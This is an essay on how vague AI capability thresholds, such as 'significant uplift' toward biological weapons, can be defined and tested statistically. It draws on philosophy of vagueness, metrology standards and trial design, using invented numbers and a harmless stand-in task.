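Decision analysts use the clarity test to find such gaps before anyone estimates probabilities. Ronald Howard described it in *Decision Analysis* in 1988 as a way of making sure that "we know what we are talking about". The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every event and measurable quantity, past, present and future, but has no judgement. A question passes if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

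To answer the question "Can this model significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use a biological weapon?", the clairvoyant would have to ask which people, compared with what, and how much help counts as significant. Knowing every fact about the model would not settle how much help is significant, because that takes judgement. A clairvoyant who knows only what happens also could not report the uplift, because uplift is the difference between what people do with a model and what the same people would have done without it, and at most one of these ever happens.

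A randomised trial avoids this problem by comparing two similar groups. Forecasters could be asked, "In a trial with 440 novices in each group, starting on February 1, 2027, will the share who finish all three tasks within eight weeks be at least 10 percentage points higher in the group with the model?" This question passes the test, or comes close, though one could still ask what counts as finishing. Forecasters can give it a probability and later find out how well they did.

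No question outside mathematics passes the test completely, but a question only needs to be clear enough for the decision at hand. A model that cannot write a coherent paragraph does not significantly help anyone on any admissible reading of "significantly", so that verdict does not require a definition. Vagueness becomes a problem when a model meets the threshold on some admissible readings and not on others.

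### A hidden boundary

Philosophers have three main accounts of such cases, and they give different meanings to a probability of having crossed the threshold. To compare them, suppose that a policy defines everything except how much help is "significant", and that a perfect trial finds an uplift of exactly 12 percentage points. Everyone agrees that less than 5 points would not be significant and that more than 20 points would be. Any limit from 5 to 20 points is an admissible reading of "significant".

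According to epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends in *Vagueness* (1994), "significant" already has a sharp boundary, but we cannot know where it is. If the boundary is at 11.8 points, someone who calls 12 points significant is right, but only by luck. The boundary depends on how people use the word, and slightly different usage might have put it at 12.1 without anyone noticing. Williamson argues that a belief that could so easily have been false is not knowledge.

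On this account, the probability that the threshold has been crossed is an ordinary probability about an unknown number, the location of the boundary. This fits the definition of uncertainty as doubt about a true value. If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere between 5 and 20 points, the chance that it lies below 12 is 7/15, or about 47%.

Most people object that nothing could have put the boundary at 11.8, since neither English speakers nor whoever wrote the policy ever drew a line there. Williamson replies that we often cannot trace how a word gets its meaning from its use, but that this does not show that use leaves the meaning open. He also argues that denying the boundary leads to a contradiction. If "this help is significant" is neither true nor false, then it isn't true, so the help isn't significant. But then "this help is significant" is false, which contradicts the assumption.

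Even if Williamson is right, the figure of 47% is poorly supported, because it assumes that all boundaries between 5 and 20 points are equally likely. If lower boundaries are likelier, with the probability density falling linearly to zero at 20 points, the chance of having crossed is 1 − (8/15)², or about 72%. When physicists disagree in this way about an unknown constant, an experiment can show who was closer, but by Williamson's own account no experiment could do that for the boundary of "significant". The theory also helps little with a missing baseline, because a sentence that mentions no baseline need not contain a hidden one.

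### True on every reading

Kit Fine's "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975) develops supervaluationism, under which a vague claim is true if it holds on every admissible way of making it precise, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. If a model's uplift is 12 points and the vague threshold admits limits of both 10 and 15, "the model has crossed the threshold" holds at 10 and fails at 15, so it is neither true nor false. "The model has either crossed the threshold or not crossed it" is still true, because it holds whichever limit is used.

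After a perfect trial, no uncertainty about the uplift remains for a probability to describe. After an imperfect one, there are two probabilities to report. Suppose the best estimate of the uplift is 12 points, with a standard uncertainty of 4 and normally distributed errors. The chance that the uplift exceeds 20 points, which would make the claim true on every reading, is about 2%. The chance that it is below 5 points, which would make the claim false on every reading, is about 4%. The remaining 94% is the chance that the uplift lies in the disputed range. This approach is similar to the vocabulary's coverage interval, which has to contain the whole set of true values, and it gives no reason to split the 94% between "crossed" and "not crossed".

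A well-known objection to supervaluationism is that it makes it true that some exact number of points is the smallest significant uplift, because every precise reading of "significant" has such a number, but doesn't make this true of any particular number. Supporters reply that the claim is harmless if it means only that any way of making the word precise would put the line somewhere. Similarly, a company may have a duty to appoint a safety officer without having a duty to appoint any particular person.

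For policy, a more serious objection seems to be that the edges of the disputed range are vague too. Somebody may reasonably think that 4 points can be significant, or that the range should end at 25, and the theory does not settle who is right. Fine's supporters can reply that "admissible" is itself vague and apply the same treatment again, but this makes the answer more complicated. In the example, extending the range to 25 points cuts the chance of a clear crossing from 2% to less than 0.1%, but a clear crossing is unlikely either way. The method works best when small changes to the edges make little difference.

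### Partly true

Degree theories, including fuzzy logic, allow a claim to be partly true. "An uplift of 12 points is significant" might be true to degree 0.47 if the degree of truth rises linearly from 0 at 5 points to 1 at 20.

A degree of truth of 0.47 is the same number as the epistemicist's probability, but it means something else. If there is a 47% chance of rain tomorrow, we will find out whether it rains, but if a claim is true to degree 0.47, there is nothing more to find out. We can still give a probability of having crossed the threshold, but only as the chance that the degree of truth is above some level, which somebody has to choose.

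The usual objection is that degrees of truth give the wrong results when claims are combined. In the most common version of fuzzy logic, the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A, and the degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two. If "the help is significant" has a degree of 0.47, then "the help is not significant" has a degree of 0.53, and "the help is significant and not significant" has a degree of 0.47, even though a contradiction should not be nearly half true. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington avoids this by having degrees of truth follow the rules of probability, which always give a contradiction zero, but her degrees are still not probabilities of some hidden fact.

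Degrees of truth should be kept separate from probabilities, even though the arithmetic can be the same. Suppose a second trial leaves two possibilities, an uplift of 8 points and an uplift of 16, each with a 50% chance. Their degrees of truth are 0.20 and 0.73, which average 0.47. The perfect trial, which found exactly 12 points, gave the same figure. More testing would move the second trial's figure to 0.20 or 0.73, but no amount of testing would change the perfect trial's. If a developer published only "47%", readers could not tell whether to ask for another experiment or a better definition.

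### Forecasting the ruling

One probability about a vague threshold that everyone can accept is the probability that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the judgement calls, will announce by a certain date that a model has crossed it. Whether this will happen is a question that passes the clarity test. On November 8, 2026, a clairvoyant who could read the next week's news would have known that Anthropic was about to report meeting its automated-research threshold, without having any view on what "dramatic acceleration" means.

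Willink describes a near equivalent in metrology, a rod with one rough end, whose length depends on where one measures it. A laboratory measures the length at several random points and reports the average. If the client wants the mean length, measuring more points reduces the uncertainty, as with the shaft's mean diameter. But the client may instead need the length at a single point and reveal which one only later. In an invented example, lengths across the end have a standard deviation of 3 µm and the laboratory measures 25 points. The standard uncertainty is then 3/√25 = 0.6 µm for the mean and √(0.6² + 3²) ≈ 3.1 µm for the client's point. Both figures are legitimate. To calculate the larger one, the laboratory treats the client's future choice as an unknown fact, much as a forecaster treats the officer's future ruling.

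However, the forecast does not measure how capable the model is. The perfect trial found an uplift of 12 points. If the officer has a 70% chance of settling on a limit of 10 points and a 30% chance of settling on 15, the chance of a ruling of "crossed" is 70%. If a stricter officer takes over, the forecast may rise to 90% even though the model and the evidence are the same. A good forecaster would also consider factors unrelated to whether a novice could make a weapon, such as commercial pressure, the views of lawyers, and the chance that the company rewrites the threshold first, as Anthropic did twice between May and July 2026.

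A threshold means more than whatever the responsible authority decides it means, because otherwise outsiders could not sensibly call a ruling mistaken. The opposite view resembles that of the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 described law as a prediction of what courts will do. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later pointed out that judges themselves cannot see law this way, since a judge who wonders what the law requires is not trying to predict the judge's own decision. Likewise, a 70% forecast gives the officer no reason to rule that a model has crossed the threshold, and an officer who treated it as a reason would only be making the forecast come true.

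An investor who wants to know whether a release will be delayed has good reason to ask for the forecast. A health ministry deciding whether to prepare for attacks by novices should instead ask for the measured uplift, with its baseline and uncertainty, and decide for itself how much uplift is significant.

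## Do statistical decision rules make sense before the quantity is defined?

Evaluators can use a statistical decision rule to turn a model's measured uplift into a verdict on whether the model has crossed a threshold. Such a rule has an error rate, such as a 5% chance of clearing a model that has crossed the threshold, but that rate depends on what counts as crossing. If the threshold has several admissible readings, the same rule can have an error rate near zero under one reading and near 100% under another, and a larger trial can widen the gap.

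### What a decision rule needs

A decision rule needs a quantity with a true value, *c*, and a limit, *T*. Evaluators never see *c* itself. They have a measured value, *m*, with a standard uncertainty, *u*, and the rule turns these into a verdict. One common rule is to announce "crossed" only if *m* is at least *T* + 1.64*u*. If measurement errors are normally distributed, a model just below the limit has about a 5% chance of a measurement that high, and a weaker model has a smaller chance. The rate of false crossings is therefore at most 5%:

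Pr(announce "crossed", given that *c* < *T*) ≤ 0.05

The rate of the opposite mistake, a missed crossing, is the chance of announcing "not crossed" when *c* is at or above *T*. Both definitions depend on where *c* truly lies relative to *T*, so a verdict cannot be a mistake if there is no fact about that.

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) that reproduces JCGM's advice on checking whether items meet requirements, calculates the radar reading at which police should fine a driver. The speed limit is 100 km/h, the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the police want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. The radar must therefore show at least 107 km/h, so almost everyone actually driving at 103 km/h avoids a fine.

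In another of OIML's examples, a supplier's resistors should have a resistance between 1,499.8 and 1,500.2 ohms, and about 90 in every 100 do. A quick inspection with slightly tighter limits accepts 84, one of which is out of range, and rejects 16, seven of which are in range. The supplier can check these figures by remeasuring the same resistors with a much more accurate instrument.

### What the metrology guides assume

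OIML's procedures apply only when the item has a single measurable property, defined in enough detail for "an essentially unique true value" to represent it reasonably well. JCGM's general *Guide* on uncertainty takes the same approach, so both documents assume that definitional uncertainty is negligible compared with other sources of uncertainty.

OIML also treats the limits as fixed constants. It acknowledges in a note that in fields such as food safety it can be hard to know where to put a limit, because the consequences of wrong decisions are hard to assess. But it regards this doubt as unrelated to measurement uncertainty and leaves the choice of limits to business or policy. A threshold worded as "significantly help" can lack both the defined quantity and the fixed limit that OIML assumes.

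According to OIML, if the measuring system were perfectly accurate, every decision would be correct and all risks would be zero. That is true of the resistors, but not of a bore that is slightly out of round, an example from *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001). A micrometer measures the distance between two points on the wall, a coordinate measuring machine fits a circle to many points, and a plug gauge finds the largest cylinder that will go in. Phillips and colleagues point out that the three diameters would differ however accurate the instruments were, because the methods measure different quantities. If the limit lay between two of these diameters, perfectly accurate instruments would lead to contradictory decisions.

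The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) requires its experts to deal with this problem when they analyse uncertainty. In *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) require each question to be clear enough that someone could determine the true answer, at least in principle. Otherwise, they argue, the question is not a proper subject for scientific assessment, and experts cannot express their uncertainty about the answer unambiguously.

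### Error rates for each reading

A simple model shows what happens when a threshold fails these conditions. Let *d* stand for one admissible reading. Each reading has its own quantity, *c*(*d*), and its own limit, *T*(*d*), and a model has crossed the threshold on that reading if *c*(*d*) ≥ *T*(*d*). The error rates of a decision rule then depend on *d* as well:

- False crossings on reading *d*: Pr(announce "crossed", given that *c*(*d*) < *T*(*d*))
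- Missed crossings on reading *d*: Pr(announce "not crossed", given that *c*(*d*) ≥ *T*(*d*))

If we delete *d* from these lines, the conditions after "given that" no longer describe anything definite, so the rates don't either.

Suppose that 200 novices attempt a task without a model and 200 others attempt it with one. Eight people (4%) succeed without the model and 20 (10%) succeed with it. These numbers are invented, but the two readings below use the limits applied earlier to real trials. On the doubling reading, the quantity is the ratio of the two success rates, which has a limit of 2 and a measured value of 2.5. On the 10-point reading, the quantity is the difference between the two rates, which has a limit of 10 percentage points and a measured value of 6.

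If the true baseline is 4%, the doubling reading requires a success rate of at least 8% with the model, and the 10-point reading requires at least 14%. If the rate is between 8% and 14%, the model has crossed the threshold on the doubling reading but not on the 10-point reading.

Now suppose that the true success rates are exactly 4% and 10%, so the model lies in that disputed range. Any verdict of "crossed" is then wrong on the 10-point reading, and any verdict of "not crossed" is wrong on the doubling reading. For a rule that always gives one of these two verdicts, it follows that

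Pr(wrong on the doubling reading) + Pr(wrong on the 10-point reading) = 1

This holds for every such rule and every sample size. For example, with 200 people per group, the rule "announce 'crossed' if the measured ratio is at least 2" gives that verdict about 71% of the time, so it is wrong 29% of the time on the doubling reading and 71% of the time on the 10-point reading. With 20,000 per group, the two error rates are practically 0% and 100%. A larger trial makes the rule more reliable on the reading it was designed for and less reliable on the other.

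### The probability of crossing on each reading

In practice, evaluators use the measured rates to estimate the probability that the threshold has been crossed. For a normal distribution, OIML's formula for this probability is Φ((*m* − *T*)/*u*), where *m* is the measured value, *T* is the threshold, *u* is the standard uncertainty, and Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls below the point *z* standard deviations above its mean. The formula assumes a flat prior, meaning that every value of the quantity seemed equally likely before the trial.

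For the 10-point reading, the standard uncertainty of the difference is

*u* = √(0.04 × 0.96/200 + 0.10 × 0.90/200) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

The measured difference is 4 points below the limit, or 1.58 standard uncertainties, so the probability of crossing is about 0.06.

Ratios have lopsided errors, so for the doubling reading it is better to use natural logarithms. The logarithm of the measured ratio exceeds that of the limit by ln 2.5 − ln 2 ≈ 0.22, with a standard uncertainty of

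*u* = √(0.96/8 + 0.90/20) ≈ 0.41

The measured value is therefore about 0.55 standard uncertainties above the limit, and the probability of crossing is about 0.71.

The table shows what happens if larger trials find the same success rates. Its last three columns give the results of three ways of combining the readings.

| People per group | Doubling reading | 10-point reading | Extra term in the variance | Equal-weight average | Separate verdicts |
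|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Open |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | Below 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.48 | Depends on the reading |
| 20,000 | Above 0.999 | Below 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.50 | Depends on the reading |

With 20,000 people per group, practically no doubt remains under either reading, so anyone who knew which reading to use would have a verdict. Yet both methods that produce a single probability still leave the outcome very uncertain.

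### Adding the vagueness to the variance

The calculation for the steel shaft treated the missing detail in the drawing as one more source of uncertainty and combined it with the instrument's. To do the same here, evaluators have to put both readings on one scale. If we take the baseline as exactly 4%, doubling it means a rise of 4 points, so the two readings amount to limits of 4 and 10 points. Their midpoint is 7. Each lies 3 points away from it, which gives a standard uncertainty of 3 points if they have equal weight. Combining this with the 2.5 points from sampling gives

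√(2.5² + 3²) ≈ 3.9 points

The measured rise of 6 points is 1 point below the midpoint, and the probability of crossing is 0.40. In the largest trial the sampling error almost disappears, but the 3 points remain, and the probability is 0.37.

This method assumes that doubt about the wording follows a bell curve around a middle value, as measurement error does. That was tolerable for the shaft, because its diameters vary continuously around a middle value and the drawing gave a fixed limit. In the trial, the middle value is a limit of 7 points, which matches neither reading. The bell curve also gives some probability to limits of 2 or 12 points, which both readings rule out.

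The method can therefore fail to reach a verdict even when both readings give the same one. Suppose a very large trial finds success rates of 4% and 15%, a rise of 11 points. The model has crossed the threshold on either reading. But if the rule requires a 95% probability of crossing, the rise must be at least about 12 points (7 + 1.64 × 3), so the evaluators would report no verdict.

The extra term also affects who gains from vague wording. If a policy requires safeguards only when evaluators are 95% sure that a model has crossed the threshold, vaguer wording makes it harder to be that sure, so a developer who wants to avoid the safeguards has a reason to write the threshold vaguely. If the policy instead requires safeguards unless evaluators are 95% sure that the model has not crossed the threshold, vaguer wording triggers the safeguards earlier. In OIML's speeding example, by contrast,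 the police cannot make the allowance larger by describing the speed limit less clearly.

### Averaging over the readings

Another option is to give each reading a weight and average the probabilities. With equal weights, the smallest trial gives 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 0.06 ≈ 0.38. The largest trial, which has 100 times as many people and the same success rates, gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.50, so the extra data leaves the evaluators with even odds.

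Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, raises the probability of a hypothesis if the data were more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. Eight successes without the model and 20 with it are equally likely whether "significant" means a doubling or a rise of 10 points, so each reading keeps its weight of one half. As the trial grows, the average approaches the total weight that the analyst gave to the readings on which the model has crossed the threshold. The average rises from 0.58 to 0.80 if the doubling reading has a weight of 0.8, and from 0.19 to 0.20 if it has a weight of 0.2.

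Assumptions about the facts, by contrast, matter less as data accumulate. The figure of 0.71 came from a flat prior on the logarithm of the ratio. A flat prior on each of the two success rates, which some statisticians would prefer, would have given about 0.67. With 20,000 people per group, the choice makes no visible difference because the data overwhelm either prior.

The weights also depend on how the analyst counts the readings. "Double" could refer to the odds of success instead of the success rate. The odds rise from 0.04/0.96 to 0.10/0.90, a factor of 2.7, so the model crosses the threshold on that reading too. Giving all three readings equal weight raises the result of the largest trial from 0.50 to 0.67, even though the model is no more capable than before and the new reading hardly differs from one already on the list.

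OIML uses the same kind of average for a factory. An inspector measures a sample of items, picks one at random and treats it as typical of future production. The probability distribution for that item is the average of the distributions for all the items, and its variance is the measurement variance plus the variance between items. The equal weights are justified because each item had the same chance of selection. That justification doesn't extend to the possible meanings of "significant", because no one chooses among them at random.

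The average makes sense if the weights describe a real unknown, such as what the policy's author had in mind or which reading an official will adopt. An increase from 0.38 to 0.50 is then informative, because the largest trial has shown that the model will count as having crossed the threshold if the official chooses the doubling reading. If there is no such unknown, the increase can mislead. A company that had decided to act at 0.45 would do nothing after the smallest trial and add safeguards after the largest, and it might tell the public that stronger evidence had changed its mind. But the largest trial also strengthened the evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold under the 10-point reading.

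### Reporting that the verdict depends on the reading

Evaluators can also apply the rule to each reading separately and combine only the verdicts. Suppose they count a reading as "crossed" if its probability is at least 0.95, "not crossed" if it is at most 0.05, and "open" otherwise. They then announce:

- "Crossed" if the model has crossed on every reading.
- "Not crossed" if it has not crossed on any reading.
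- "Depends on the reading" if at least one reading gives "crossed" and at least one gives "not crossed".
- "Open" in all other cases.

The smallest trial is inconclusive because neither 0.71 nor 0.06 is extreme enough. The 10-point reading is nearly settled, and about 220 people per group would settle it at the same success rates. The doubling reading would need about 1,800. Beyond that size, more participants can't change the announcement unless the success rates change, so the evaluators can stop recruiting.

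An "open" result is different from one that "depends on the reading". OIML illustrates an open result with an uncertainty interval that extends across the limit, labelled "Conformity cannot be decided". A more precise measurement may move the whole interval to one side. When two readings of the threshold give conflicting results, more precision doesn't help, because the results can still conflict however narrow both intervals are.

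This treatment also has an error rate that people can state without choosing a reading. Suppose the model has not crossed on one of the listed readings. The evaluators would announce "crossed" by mistake only if they got "crossed" on every reading, including that one. The chance of this is no greater than the chance of a false crossing on that reading alone, which the rule keeps to about 5%. The same argument applies to every listed reading and to mistaken announcements of "not crossed". Whichever listed reading turns out to be right, the chance of announcing a wrong definite verdict is therefore at most about 5%, but the evaluators will give definite verdicts less often.

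The 5% promise covers only the readings on the list, which may omit the one a regulator later adopts. If the list includes a far-fetched reading, almost every result will depend on the reading. Adding a reading can remove a definite verdict but never create one, so anyone who dislikes a verdict of "crossed" has a motive to suggest another reading. In the largest trial with success rates of 4% and 15%, for example, both readings give "crossed", but adding a third that requires five times the baseline would change the announcement to "depends on the reading". Somebody has to judge whether that third reading fits the threshold's purpose.

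The announcement doesn't imply any particular action either. BSI's *statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, a standard that covers tests with measurement uncertainty, gives no rules for acting on an inconclusive result. A company that has agreed to add safeguards if a model crosses the threshold still has to decide what to do when the answer depends on how the threshold is defined.

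### Is a 5% error rate worth stating?

An error rate can be badly misleading if it is published without the definition it assumes. Suppose a company designs its procedure to detect a 10-point increase in success rate and announces that it has at most a 5% chance of missing a crossing. The trial has 2,000 people per group, and the true success rates are 4% without AI help and 10% with it. The procedure will almost certainly give "not crossed", which is correct on the 10-point reading. But if significant help means a doubling of the success rate, the procedure will miss the crossing nearly every time, and a reader who understands the term that way cannot tell this from the published 5%.

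Such a claim would also be hard to check afterwards. The resistor supplier can measure the accepted resistors more accurately and count the bad ones. If evaluators repeated their trials on ten models with far more participants, they would know the ratios and differences almost exactly, but they still could not count the wrong verdicts until someone chose a reading of the threshold.

The force of this argument depends on the size of the gap in the definition. Otherwise it would rule out error rates everywhere, much as Kacker's would rule out coverage intervals for ordinary measurands. A car's speed also depends on details that the law leaves out, such as the exact moment of measurement, but these matter little beside a radar uncertainty of 2%, so the real chance of a wrongful fine should be close to the calculated one. In the trial, by contrast, the choice of reading moves the error rate from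 almost 0% to almost 100%.

The better argument for decision rules is that a rule tied to an operational definition is valid for that definition. If a policy specifies the task, the participants, the time allowed and a limit of twice the baseline success rate, there is a fact about whether a model exceeds that limit, and the rule's 5% error rate has its ordinary meaning. Evaluators only need to state which definition their error rate applies to. They don't need to accept the radical view, which Mari rejects, that a quantity is nothing more than the operation that measures it.

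Phillips and colleagues explain that a laboratory calibration holds only under stated conditions. If a technician calibrates a micrometer with flat, parallel blocks, anyone using it to measure the diameter of a ball has to work out a new uncertainty, because small faults in the jaws matter much more for a ball. Similarly, an evaluator who has a 5% error rate for a harmless laboratory task needs further evidence before quoting that rate for making a weapon.

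EFSA similarly uses what Benford and colleagues call standardised assessments. These follow a fixed procedure that covers every step, often including the required studies and calculations, and that both scientists and decision-makers have accepted as an appropriate basis for decisions. The scientists still have to check each case for uncertainties that the procedure does not cover. If these are substantial, they may have to set the procedure aside and design an assessment for that case. A capability test could work the same way, with a fixed rule for ordinary models and a separate review when, for example, a model's main strength is in something the test does not include.

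Fixing a rule in advance is useful even if people disagree with its definition. In the trial with 200 people per group, a company that waited for the results could truthfully report either that the model had more than doubled the success rate or that the increase was well short of 10 points. If it had to state its interpretation of the threshold before recruiting anyone, it could not wait to see which interpretation gave the result it preferred.

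Some results don't require a choice of reading. If the success rates had been 4% and 40%, with 200 people per group, the probability of crossing would have exceeded 0.999 on both readings. Showing that a model has not crossed the threshold can be harder. If eight people succeed without the model and nine with it, the result is clearly "not crossed" on the 10-point reading, but the probability of a doubling is still about 0.11, because eight successes are too few to estimate the baseline precisely. A larger trial could settle this case without changing the threshold's wording.

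Statistical decision rules make sense for a vague threshold if evaluators either state which reading of the threshold the error rate applies to or give a definite verdict only when every reading they list gives the same result. Evaluators can't meaningfully assign an error rate to the vague wording itself.

### Whether to define or measure next

Evaluators who have an unsettled result can compare what a perfect trial would achieve with what a fixed definition would achieve. In the trial with success rates of 4% and 10%, the true baseline is almost certainly below 10%. At such baselines, a rise of 10 points is always more than a doubling, so any model that crosses on the 10-point reading also crosses on the doubling reading. This leaves three possibilities:

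- The model has crossed on both readings: 0.06.
- It has crossed on neither: 1 − 0.71 = 0.29.
- It has crossed only on the doubling reading: 0.71 − 0.06 = 0.65.

A perfect trial would therefore have a 65% chance of leaving a verdict that depends on the reading. Suppose instead that someone fixes the definition, nobody runs another trial, and the evaluators announce the more probable verdict. They would announce "crossed" on the doubling reading, with a 29% chance of being wrong, or "not crossed" on the 10-point reading, with a 6% chance of being wrong. Both risks are less than half of 65%, so the evaluators should work on the definition next.

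With a different baseline, the same two readings can lead to the opposite recommendation. Suppose that 20 out of 200 people (10%) succeed without the model and 44 out of 200 (22%) succeed with it. The probability that the model crosses the threshold is 0.65 on the doubling reading and 0.71 on the 10-point reading. If the true baseline is exactly 10%, both readings require a 20% success rate with the model, so they can disagree only to the extent that the baseline differs from 10%. By numerical calculation, the chance that they would still disagree after a perfect trial is about 10%. Fixing the definition without further testing would leave a 29% to 35% chance of a wrong verdict, so the evaluators should recruit more people before settling the definition.

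The comparison ignores costs, and recruiting 1,800 novices per group costs far more than editing a sentence. But the evaluators may not have the authority to edit it. Benford and colleagues make scientists responsible for analysing uncertainty and decision-makers responsible for resolving what it means for the decision. In most of EFSA's work, according to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the terms of reference set the question for the scientists. For a capability threshold, the evaluators would correspondingly send the possible readings back to whoever wrote the policy. It would be best to send them without the results, because anyone who has seen probabilities of 0.71 and 0.06 knows which verdict each reading will produce.

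## How can a threshold be defined more exactly, and what is lost?

When evaluators report conflicting readings of a threshold, the policy author can rule some out by filling the gaps in the wording one by one, tying the baseline to a date, or naming a test and a passing score. The author can also leave the main threshold vague and add earlier warning levels that are easier to measure.

The British government recommends basing thresholds on specific, testable observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model has met them. Pistillo (2025) quotes this advice in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, in a review of criticisms of AI companies' policies. One criticism is that loosely defined thresholds allow different interpretations, which stops them from working as triggers for safeguards.

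A threshold can meet the British standard and still be useless. For example, everybody would agree on whether a model's name has more than six letters, but there is no use in a threshold based on that. So a definition has to pick out one quantity that is worth measuring.

### An illustrative definition

The phrase "meaningful uplift to novices" leaves seven gaps in its measurand. If each gap can acceptably be filled in just two ways, the phrase could describe 128 different quantities, and each gap that the author fills halves that number. The table fills the gaps one at a time with invented choices, then sets the limit. "Task T" is a harmless laboratory task with a fixed final check.

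| Gap | Words added | Readings excluded | Quantities left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Science or engineering graduates who have never worked in a biology laboratory, each working alone | Trained microbiologists, people without a degree, teams | 64 |
| Baseline | Similar people with the web and the best public AI models of December 2023 | Comparisons with no AI, or with last year's models | 32 |
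| Task | Completing Task T | Written plans, exam questions, help with a single step | 16 |
| Outcome | Task T stands in for making weapons able to kill at least 1,000 people | Poisons that could kill only a few people | 8 |
| Time and money | Within 12 weeks, with equipment and materials supplied | Help that takes a year to pay off, help with buying materials | 4 |
| Safeguards | Safeguards off, web search on, no extra training in biology | The model as the public gets it, specialised versions | 2 |
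| Measure of help | Share of people who complete the task, counting dropouts as failures | Time saved, partial progress | 1 |
| How much help | At least 10 percentage points more | A doubling, any statistically significant increase | 1 |

Under the complete definition, a model gives novices meaningful uplift if the share who complete Task T within 12 weeks is at least 10 percentage points higher with the model than with the web and the best public AI models of December 2023. The entries for users, equipment, safeguards and dropouts apply to the trial. The number of participants and the required confidence belong to the decision rule, not the definition.

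Each choice excludes something that a reasonable person might worry about, such as a rise in the success rate from 1% to 9%, or a halving of the time people need. The choice of task can also make the threshold impossible to reach. If 92% of people could complete Task T with the tools of 2023, no model could raise the success rate by 10 percentage points.

Tying the baseline to a date settles which tools the author meant, but the baseline becomes harder to reproduce each year. Search engines now show answers written by AI, and many web pages contain text from later models, so testers need an archived copy of the web or a good filter. Somebody also has to keep the old models running. Comparable participants are harder to find than the tools are to reconstruct, since a graduate recruited in 2027 may already have learned a good deal from newer models.

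Some detail is still missing. The definition does not specify where to recruit the graduates, what to pay them, or how much practice they should have with AI. Suppose that different acceptable ways of recruiting could shift the measured uplift by up to 2 points in either direction, with all values in between equally likely. The standard uncertainty due to the definition is then 2/√3 ≈ 1.2 points. In the earlier example of a trial with 200 people per group, sampling error was 2.5 points, so the combined figure is

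√(2.5² + 1.2²) ≈ 2.8 points

The recruitment gap hardly matters in a trial of that size. With 2,000 people per group, sampling error falls to about 0.8 points, which is less than the 1.2 points of uncertainty left by the definition. A paragraph about recruitment would be worth adding only for a trial that large.

### When the procedure defines the quantity

The illustrative definition makes uplift a method-defined measurand, a quantity that exists only relative to a specified procedure. Industry has long relied on such quantities, a well-known example being Rockwell hardness, which was devised in 1919.

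Low (2001), in *Rockwell Hardness Measurement of Metallic Materials*, describes the procedure. On the scale for hard steels, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a force of about 98 newtons and records the depth. It raises the force to 1,471 newtons, holds it there for a set time, returns to 98 newtons and records the depth again. If the cone is *h* millimetres deeper the second time, the hardness is

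100 − *h*/0.002

An extra indentation depth of 0.08 mm gives a Rockwell hardness of 60. The number has no unit, and the formula was chosen for convenience. Low explains that Rockwell hardness cannot be measured independently, because its value depends on how the test method is defined. Holding the force longer or using a different tip changes the number, and the American standard distinguishes 30 scales by their forces and tips.

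A Rockwell measurement can still be wrong. For example, the diamond may be worn or the machine may apply too much force. But a technician can find and correct these departures from the procedure without first having to ask what "hardness" means, as they would if the specification required a steel part to be "significantly hard".

Even this kind of definition took decades to tighten. Around 2000, countries still had no international agreement on any Rockwell scale and used their own versions. When NIST released its first reference blocks for the hard-steel scale in 1998, their values differed from those American industry had been using, mostly for the hardest metals. Some users had to buy a new diamond before their machines would pass the checks.

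*Developing definitions of conventional hardness tests for use by National Metrology Institutes* (Low, Germak and colleagues, 2021) describes how an international working group tried to define hardness tests more exactly. Industrial standards allow a range for most test settings so that they suit many machines and materials. The group wanted a single value for each setting, but it settled for narrower ranges for some settings because a speed that suits one material is wrong for another. By 2021 it had published a definition of only one hardness scale, though it had recently approved several more. The definitions may change as the methods improve.

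While the machine holds the force constant, the tip sinks quickly at first and then more slowly. The group therefore chose hold times at the long end of the range that industry allowed, where a small timing error makes the least difference. For the same reason, an uplift trial should end when few participants are close to finishing. If a quarter of all participants would complete Task T in week 13, a 12-week limit is exact, but the result depends heavily on the choice of limit.

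### Does the number track the harm?

Manufacturers care about Rockwell hardness because it correlates with properties they need, such as tensile strength and resistance to wear. A bearing company can test this by running soft and hard bearings until they fail and seeing whether the hard ones last longer. If the correlation fails for a new alloy, the company can stop relying on the number for that alloy.

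Nobody can do the same for a weapons threshold, because it would mean letting people try to make a weapon. Researchers can check weaker links, such as whether people who complete Task T also do well at a different harmless task that requires the same skills. This is evidence of construct validity, but it doesn't test the link to the harm itself. A precise definition nearly eliminates doubt about which quantity to measure, but it doesn't reduce doubt about whether that quantity matters. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, concludes that existing benchmarks and audits often have weak construct validity.

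Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace much of the trouble to an unstated assumption. People treat a benchmark score as a direct measurement of capability, but it is an inference, and the inference needs a theory of what it means to be capable. They set out several theories, mostly from educational testing:

- In classical test theory, a score is true ability plus random error, and every question counts equally. Most AI benchmarks assume this when they report an average.
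- In item response theory, a hidden ability determines the chance of answering each question, and some questions reveal more about it than others. Two models with the same number of correct answers can therefore have different abilities.
- In cognitive diagnostic models, a question requires particular skills. In one version a person needs all of them, and in another any one is enough.

An invented example shows how much the theory can matter for a threshold. Suppose Task T has three independent stages. With model A, novices succeed at the stages 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, and with model B they succeed at each stage 60% of the time.

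| Theory of the task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the stages | 63% | 60% |
| All three stages are necessary | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 8% | 0.6³ ≈ 22% |
| Any one stage is enough | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 99% | 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94% |

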